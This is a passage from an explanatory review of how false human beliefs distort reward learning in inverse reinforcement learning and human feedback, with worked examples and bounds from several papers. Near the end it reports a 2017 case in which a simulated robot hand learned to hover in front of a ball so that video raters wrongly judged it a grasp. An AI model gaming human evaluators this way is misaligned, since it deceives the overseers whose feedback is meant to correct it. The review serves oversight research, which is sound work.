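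IRL with the real dynamics failed to learn the user's rewards. A variant of Herman's method that estimated the rewards and beliefs together did better than random, but much worse than Reddy and colleagues' approach. Their approach first estimated the user's beliefs on known tasks, then gave those beliefs to an IRL program, which recovered accurate rewards. They show the results only in a plot, averaged over ten tasks, each repeated with ten random starting points.

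A single row of the grid shows why the first two approaches have trouble. Suppose a user has the left and right keys mixed up and wants to reach the fifth square. They press left from the fourth square and right from the sixth. Someone who knows the keys and wants to get away from the fifth square does the same. IRL with the real dynamics assumes the user knows the keys, so it infers the opposite of what the user wants. Joint estimation can represent both explanations, but these presses don't favour either.

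If the program is given the user's target, the fifth square, it can immediately infer that they have mixed up the keys. It can then interpret their presses correctly when the target is unknown.

The comparison shows the value of known tasks more than that of a particular algorithm, because the best method had information about the user that joint estimation tries to do without. The simulated user also met all of the program's assumptions, as in the team's other tests on the grid.

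### When people judge a robot instead of steering it

False beliefs can also affect the feedback people give a machine. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, consider people who rate a robot's behaviour. Earlier methods assumed that they understood how the robot works. But someone might give a low rating to a route through a narrow doorway because they think the robot will get stuck. A program that relies on the earlier assumption could infer that they dislike the doorway.

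Gong and Zhang's method uses the ratings to infer the person's reward function and their beliefs about the robot together. It gives a range of likely values for each instead of a single best guess. They tested it in a simulation and with users whose beliefs were biased by the robot's appearance. They report that it could recover people's true preferences, while methods that assumed correct beliefs could misread them completely.

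This is encouraging because it includes real people, but the impossibility result still applies. The method needs priors over beliefs and preferences, and a model of how the two produce ratings. If two combinations of beliefs and preferences predict the same ratings, the choice between them depends on the priors, as it does for the drink button.

How much a person's judgment depends on their beliefs also varies with what they see. Someone who has watched the robot pass through the doorway can rate the result without predicting anything, but if the recording stops in front of the doorway, they have to imagine the rest. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) addresses choices between unfinished pieces of behaviour like this, and how to separate people's goals from their beliefs when they make them. If a person rates the route badly when the recording stops early but well when it runs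 to the end, a designer could infer that the low rating probably came from a false expectation.

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, show that feedback can reflect what people believe about the dynamics as well as what they want. Standard methods can then wrongly infer a preference from a misconception. The problem can therefore arise even when a machine learns only from people's opinions of its work, and not from the actions they take.

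### Aims that refer to things that don't exist

In all these examples, the person is wrong about what will happen but right about what exists. The cup, the plate and the fifth square are all real. The methods depend on this, because they use the same set of states to describe the believed and the real dynamics. So once a program has found the person's reward function, it can apply that function to the real world.

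*The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how AI systems could learn human values, describes someone who wants ghosts to be happy. This person wants it to be true, not just to believe it. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a machine should do for them, even if it knows exactly what they believe and want.

The essay starts with a person who reasons ideally, to show that the difficulty doesn't come from bias or poor planning. This person cares about things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they never observe directly but infer from what they see and hear. Their values are therefore defined in terms of their own model of the world. A machine that uses the same model will make the same wrong predictions as the person, but a better model may contain nothing that matches what the person cares about.

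Satisfying the person's own judgment doesn't solve the problem. If a machine asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures, they may rank one highly because its pictures don't show a mass killing. The machine could then learn that they prefer killings to go unreported. Some values also never show in behaviour. A person may care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, so those choices can't show how much they care.

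Many concepts match something in the real world. Even a machine with a very different model could recognise trees, because they form a repeating pattern, and examining one helps to predict what others are like. The unsolved problem is how to tell when something in a person's model has such a match, and how to find it.

The problem could also come up with controls. Someone steering the dot might believe in impetus, the force that medieval theory placed inside moving objects, and want the impetus to run out just as the dot reaches the target. The real dot has only a position and a velocity, but the machine can still help by bringing the dot to rest at the target. If the person wants the dot to stop there with some impetus saved for the next trip, no combination of position and velocity matches what they want.

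## How much wrong beliefs distort learned preferences

A program that learns people's preferences usually assumes that they know the real dynamics. If they don't, it attributes the effects of their false beliefs to their preferences. For example, the two people at the drink button both press it 86% of the time, and the button actually works half the time. A program that assumes they know this estimates that both value the drink at 3.6, because 0.5 × 3.6 = 1.8. But the keen person, who believes the button works 60% of the time, values the drink at 3, and the confident person, who believes it works 90% of the time, values it at 2.

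These errors are proportional to how wrong the beliefs are, and they matter only if they change a decision. If the robot can hand over the snack worth 1.2 instead, it still presses the button for both people because it thinks pressing is worth 1.8. This suits the keen person but leaves the confident person 0.2 worse off each time.

If errors always behaved like this, designers could ignore small false beliefs. Researchers have proved results that point both ways.

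### A tiny error in the model and a large error in the reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, by Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan, contains one result of each kind. Their program represents the reward function with one or more unknown numbers, θ, and picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. They measure the error in the program's model of the person by the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the modelled ones, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true θ and the inferred one.

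The pessimistic result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as lever positions. For any model and any set of recordings, Hong and colleagues can construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model as little as we like, in every state and for every reward function. The program's estimate of that person's reward still has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A θ near 0 means they prefer low numbers, and a θ near 1 means they prefer high ones. The program assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, which is correct except when θ is below 0.001. In that case, the person hugely overrates a tiny region around 1. When they pick 1, the program infers that θ is near 1, although it is really near 0.

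This person almost never makes the choice that misleads the program. If the region is a trillionth of the range wide, and the person's bias makes each number in it a billion times more likely (the factor used in the example), they still pick from it less than once in a thousand times. The recordings count as likely only because no other single number is more likely. Hong's team call the construction adversarial and doubt that it would occur in practice.

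### When the error stays in proportion

Their optimistic result needs an extra condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, as θ moves away from the value that best explains an action, the action must become steadily less probable, at a rate set by a constant *c*. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^{*} \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where θ* is the true value, θ̂ is the inferred one and D̄ is the divergence averaged over the states the person visits. Since this limits the squared error, a model with a quarter of the divergence only halves the limit on the error itself.

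The condition can fail in simple tasks. In the paper's 3-by-3 grid example, moving up is the best choice if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. Someone who moves up could therefore have a low θ or a high one, and a slight error in the model could switch the program's estimate from one to the other.

Even where the condition holds, *c* can be very small. For a person who knows that the drink button works half the time, *c* is the smallest value of 0.25 × *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of pressing. If the drink could be worth anything from 0 to 10, *c* is about 0.0017, and the formula multiplies the divergence by about 1,200. *c* is so small because people who value the drink at 9 and at 10 both press about 99% of the time, so their behaviour hardly distinguishes them.

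For false beliefs about the dynamics, Hong's team also limit the divergence:

$$\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}} \;\le\; \frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\Delta_P$$

Here |𝒜| is the number of actions and *R*max is the size of the largest reward. To get Δ_P, we add up the absolute differences between the believed and assumed probabilities of each next state, then take the largest total over all states and actions. For example, suppose a move either works or leaves the person where they are. If they think it works 85% of the time when it works 80% of the time, Δ_P is 0.1.

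With that Δ_P, five actions, a maximum reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit on the divergence is 100. This guarantees nothing, because the divergence between two Boltzmann-rational people in such a task can't exceed about 22, whatever they believe. The values of two actions can differ by at most 20, so each person takes even the worst action with a probability of at least e⁻²⁰/5. Δ_P would have to be 0.0001 to bring the limit down to 0.1. A slightly tighter proof could drop the number of actions from the formula, but that would only lower the limit from 100 to 20.

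The formula is even less useful for the person who forgets inertia. They are certain the dot will be at 0.52, but it is certain to be at 0.58, so Δ_P has its largest possible value, 2. It would still be 2 if they were certain the dot would be at 0.579, even though that is much closer to the true position.

### What happened in the experiments

These formulas describe the worst case, so experiments are a better guide to what usually happens. Hong and colleagues first used three small grids in which 30% of moves go in the wrong direction. A simulated person can try to get past squares of lava to a goal worth 3, or settle for a waypoint worth 1. The person underestimates how often moves go wrong, a mistake known as the illusion of control, and so prefers the goal more strongly than someone who understood the risk would. A program built on the assumption that the person understands the risk will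 therefore overestimate how much they value the goal.

The error in the inferred value grew as the person's belief became more wrong, but slightly wrong beliefs caused only small errors. In one grid, both the error and the divergence in behavior rose faster than in the others. The error therefore depended less on how wrong the belief was than on how much it changed what the person did.

The results were similar in a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls. Simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines push the lander sideways, which could leave them short of the landing pad. The program had to infer where the pad was. We would expect its errors to be modest, because a player who stops slightly short makes the pad seem slightly nearer than it is.

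In the last test, ten people played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained one program to imitate them all. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, much as Reddy's team saw with their own players. Hong's team then inferred the landing pad's position from the imitator's behaviour, using a series of models that mixed near-optimal play with the imitator's play. The inferred position became more accurate as the imitator's share of the mix increased.

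This is weaker evidence about real people than it appears. Each model in the series mixed in more of the policy that produced the data, so the divergence was mathematically certain to fall. A designer who adds a plausible bias to a model can't be certain that it will bring the model closer to how people actually behave. The test also doesn't show why the players crashed, because a model that imitates them would reproduce crashes whether they came from late reactions or false beliefs.

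In all these experiments the program had only one unknown number to find, which made its task much easier.

### Why other proofs give the opposite verdict

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two reward functions equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that if a program assumes the wrong transition model for a person's planning, it isn't guaranteed to infer a reward function equivalent to the person's. This holds for the Boltzmann rule and for almost any other sensible account of how people act.

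The proof relies on the fact that we can infer only an action's average reward from behaviour. If a button has two equally likely results and we add 10 to the reward for one and subtract 10 from the reward for the other, a person who knows the odds will act as before, but someone who believes the odds are different will not.

Requiring exactly the same ranking is strict, and Skalse and Abate presumed that an almost correct transition model would give a similar ranking. A year later, they tested this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) by measuring the distance between reward functions. They first remove every difference between two reward functions that can't affect the ranking of policies, then scale both to the same length and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rankings are identical, and it can't exceed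 1. They prove that if the transition model has any error, however small, the distance can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which they consider very large.

An invented example shows how this and Hong's result can both be true. A robot's button either pours a drink, which a person values at 100, or spills it, which they value at −101. Doing nothing is worth 0. The button pours 51% of the time, but the person thinks it pours 50% of the time. They expect pressing to be worth 50 − 50.5 = −0.5, so they press only 38% of the time. Someone with the same preferences who knew the correct odds would expect 51 − 49.49 = 1.51 and press 82% of the time.

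A program that assumes the person knows the real odds will conclude that pressing is worth −0.5 to them. The table shows some of the rewards it could infer.

| | Value of pouring | Value of spilling | Real value of pressing | Ordinary distance from the truth | Skalse and Abate's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's true rewards | 100 | −101 | 1.51 | 0 | 0 |
| Inferred, if the program knows the value of spilling | 96.06 | −101 | −0.5 | 3.9 | 1 |
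| Inferred, if it knows neither | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 142 | 1 |
| Also possible, if it knows neither | −100 | 103.06 | −0.5 | 286 | 1 |

In the second row, the program infers the value of pouring to within 4%, which counts as a success under Hong's measure. However, the true rewards favour pressing, while the inferred ones favour doing nothing. The rankings are exact opposites, so Skalse and Abate's distance is at its maximum.

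One argument against using ordinary distance to compare rewards is that it doesn't reliably reflect differences in what a person wants. If we multiply all of someone's rewards by 1,000, the distance is huge, but the person still wants the same things. If the rewards are tiny, reversing all of them changes what the person wants, but the distance is still tiny.

But a reversed ranking doesn't always cause a large loss. The robot in the example loses only 1.51 per choice, even though the two results of pressing differ by 201. If the real chance of pouring were 50.01%, the ranking would reverse only if the values were much more finely balanced, such as 100 and −100.01. Pressing would then be worth 0.015, and the person would think it was worth −0.005. The distance would still be 1, but the loss would be about a hundred times smaller.

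### More than one reward that fits

The last two rows of the table show a different problem. When both values are unknown, infinitely many pairs explain the person's behaviour equally well. Hong and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a single θ fits best, saying that they regard identifiability as a separate subject. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. Their own measure treats all three inferred rows as the same answer because they give the same ranking for this button.

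The rows stop being interchangeable when the robot moves to another machine. If the new machine has separate buttons for pouring and spilling, a robot using the second row would pour the drink, as the person wants, but one using the last row would spill it on purpose. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee the right behaviour under new dynamics, even if the program's model of the person is perfect. A longer article, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), analyses both problems together, so that designers can work out how accurate a model has to be before they rely on its inferences.

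Limiting the rewards that the program considers can help with both. If the program knows the value of spilling, the last two rows disappear. Skalse and Abate mention this way around their own result but warn that the allowed rewards must include the true one. Hong's experiments limited the rewards very strictly, since only one number was unknown and its true value was inside the range the program searched.

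By contrast, being wrong about β does no harm in Skalse and Abate's analysis, because changing β affects behaviour in the same way as multiplying all the rewards by a constant, which doesn't change the ranking. Ghosal's team found in simulations that overestimating β was harmful, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Skalse and Abate assume that the program is given the person's complete, exact policy, while Ghosal's program had to learn from limited demonstrations, in which a single mistake could have a large effect.

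### How much performance a mismatch can cost

A third way to judge an inferred reward is to ask how much worse a machine performs when it learns from it. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study an expert and a learner whose machines respond differently. For example, a self-driving car might learn from someone who drives another model. They compare the learner's performance with what it would have achieved if the expert had used the learner's own machine, and prove that

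$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \Delta$$

where Δ measures the difference between the two machines in the same way as Δ_P. With the earlier numbers, the loss is at most 0.9 × 1 ÷ 0.01 × 0.1 = 9. Total discounted reward in this task runs from −10 to 10, so the formula rules out the worst half of the possible losses. At γ = 0.99 the limit would be 99 × 100 × 0.1 = 990 on a range of 200, which rules out nothing. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, so a better general formula isn't available.

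The formula doesn't transfer directly to false beliefs because Viano's expert acts correctly on a different machine, and the learner copies how often the expert visits each state. The person who forgets inertia uses the same machine as everyone else but ends up in states they never meant to visit.

Another of their results does transfer, because it compares the policies of two Boltzmann-rational planners with the same reward but different transition models. One model can represent the person's beliefs and the other the real dynamics. With the same numbers, however, the upper bound on the difference between the policies is about 9.7, which is uninformative because the difference can't exceed 2.

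Viano's team also propose a learning method for when the mismatch is unknown. The learner looks for a policy that would match the expert even under the least favourable dynamics within a chosen range. In their experiments, this method performed more steadily than the standard one. They suggest combining it with methods that estimate the expert's dynamics, because estimates always contain some error. A system that estimates a user's beliefs could also combine the two approaches, although someone would still have to choose the range.

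### When false beliefs make people easier to read

So far, false beliefs have only been an obstacle to learning what people want. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, find that they can also help, provided that the program knows about them. They simulate biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. For the illusion of control, they raise each real probability to a power *n* and rescale:

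$$\tilde{P}(s'|s,a) = \frac{P(s'|s,a)^{n}}{\sum_{s''} P(s''|s,a)^{n}}$$

If a move works 80% of the time, a person with *n* = 2 believes it works 94% of the time. A person with *n* below 1 underestimates how often the move works, and at *n* = 0.1 thinks it works about 53% of the time.

Chan and colleagues tested a program in 20 random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. They gave the program the correct model of the simulated person and measured how much probability it gave to the true reward function after watching 30 actions. Every type of bias except one, a bias in how people value gains and losses, made the inference better at some strength than it was for a perfectly rational person. Optimism helped most, followed by the formula above at *n* = 0.1, which represents someone who thinks they have less control than they do.

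Optimism can make a person's preferences easier to infer. In a small grid with a hole and two prizes, a rational person beside the hole moves away from it whichever prize they prefer, so the move doesn't reveal their preference. An optimist thinks slipping is unlikely and heads straight for the preferred prize, going up for one and down for the other.

A driving simulation gave a similar result for people who plan only a short way ahead. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged much the same way under all four possible reward functions, so the program learned almost nothing about which one the driver had. A driver who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on the reward function. On average, watching this driver was as informative as narrowing the four possibilities down to two.

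Biases look especially useful when compared with perfect rationality, because a perfectly rational person always takes the better option and so never shows how much better it is. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes picks the worse option, and how often they do so shows the size of the difference. Chan's team prove that this kind of noise can reveal everything about a reward in cases where perfect rationality reveals nothing. In the random environments, though, optimism and misjudged control, each at its best strength, also beat the best level of noise.

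The benefit disappears if the program doesn't know about the bias. When Chan's team had it assume Boltzmann-rational behaviour, its conclusions could be less accurate than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. Their choice of β = 10 may be partly responsible, because it makes the program treat even modest mistakes as nearly impossible. But a program that assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed random noise. This suggests that knowing roughly how a user misjudges the controls could help an assistive machine more than a carefully fitted noise level.

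These tests used only simulated people. Chan and colleagues explain that they had little choice, because to study real people they would need to know those people's true rewards, which researchers can learn only by making assumptions about the same biases.

### When people misjudge what an AI did

People also train AI systems by rating their behaviour, and they can be wrong about what they saw. In a case from 2017, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judged it from video and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it. Their approval taught the system to put the hand there instead of grasping the ball.

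Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that a program should model what evaluators believe the AI did and apply their ratings to that. They describe behaviour by features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. The true value of a piece of behaviour, ξ, and the rating of an observation of it, *o*, are then

$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega \qquad\qquad G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega} \varepsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

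where *R*_ω is how much the evaluator values feature ω, λ_ω is how strongly the feature is really present, and ε_ω is how strongly the evaluator believes it is present. An earlier version of the idea had people form probabilities over whole sequences of states, which Lang and Forré consider unrealistic.

Suppose an evaluator values a grasp at 10 and reaching the ball at 1. In one video, the hand stops in front of the ball, but the evaluator thinks they see a grasp and scores the video 11. A program that assumes the evaluator saw correctly learns that reaching the ball without grasping it is worth 11, while one that accounts for the evaluator's mistaken belief learns only that the two features are worth 11 together. If a second video clearly shows the gap between the hand and the ball and the evaluator scores it 1, the second program can work out both values.

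The second video matters because the program needs ratings of enough different combinations of believed features. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the beliefs it covers are varied enough to determine the value of everything that can happen in the environment. Similarly, estimating beliefs about controls requires several known tasks.

The program also needs to be right about what the evaluator believed. If it assumes they only half believed in the grasp, it will solve 0.5*R* + 1 = 11 and value a grasp at 20 instead of 10. Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to specify people's beliefs exactly, but they prove that a substitute model can be good enough if its features translate into the person's own by a linear formula that also fits the person's beliefs. They suggest building such substitutes from large AI models, whose internal representations may already contain the features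 people care about. The proposal is based on theory and worked examples, so we don't yet know whether such a model would capture the mistakes evaluators actually make.

### Which assumption about people the results support

Assuming that people act optimally in the real world is a reasonable approximation when their false beliefs barely change what they do and the program has few unknown values to find. Hong's experiments support it under those conditions, and Viano's formula supports it for machines that only have to perform well over a short horizon. The test with the imitator of the ten players doesn't depend on people being optimal, either in the real world or under their beliefs, because any model that predicts their behaviour better would work.

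Chan's simulations support the assumption that people act optimally given their own beliefs, and so does the experiment in which Reddy's team estimated a user's beliefs before inferring rewards. Lang and Forré make a similar assumption about evaluators, whom they model as correctly rating what they think they saw. In all of this work, the program gets the beliefs from a source other than the behaviour it is interpreting. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result explains why it needs some outside help like this.

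Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't guarantee success for either assumption. An estimate of someone's beliefs is also a transition model, and unless it is exactly right, the theorem applies to it too. Even so, one wrong model can be much better than another. At the drink button, let *b* be the chance of success the person believes in, *b̂* the chance the program thinks they believe in, and *r* the true value of the drink. The program infers

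$$\hat{r} = \frac{b}{\hat b}\; r$$

A program that assumes people know the real dynamics sets *b̂* to the real chance of success. For the confident person, that chance is 0.5, so the program infers a value of 3.6. Setting *b̂* to 0.8 would give 2.25, much closer to the true value of 2. But for someone who knows the real chance, setting *b̂* to 0.8 would make the inferred value more than a third too low.
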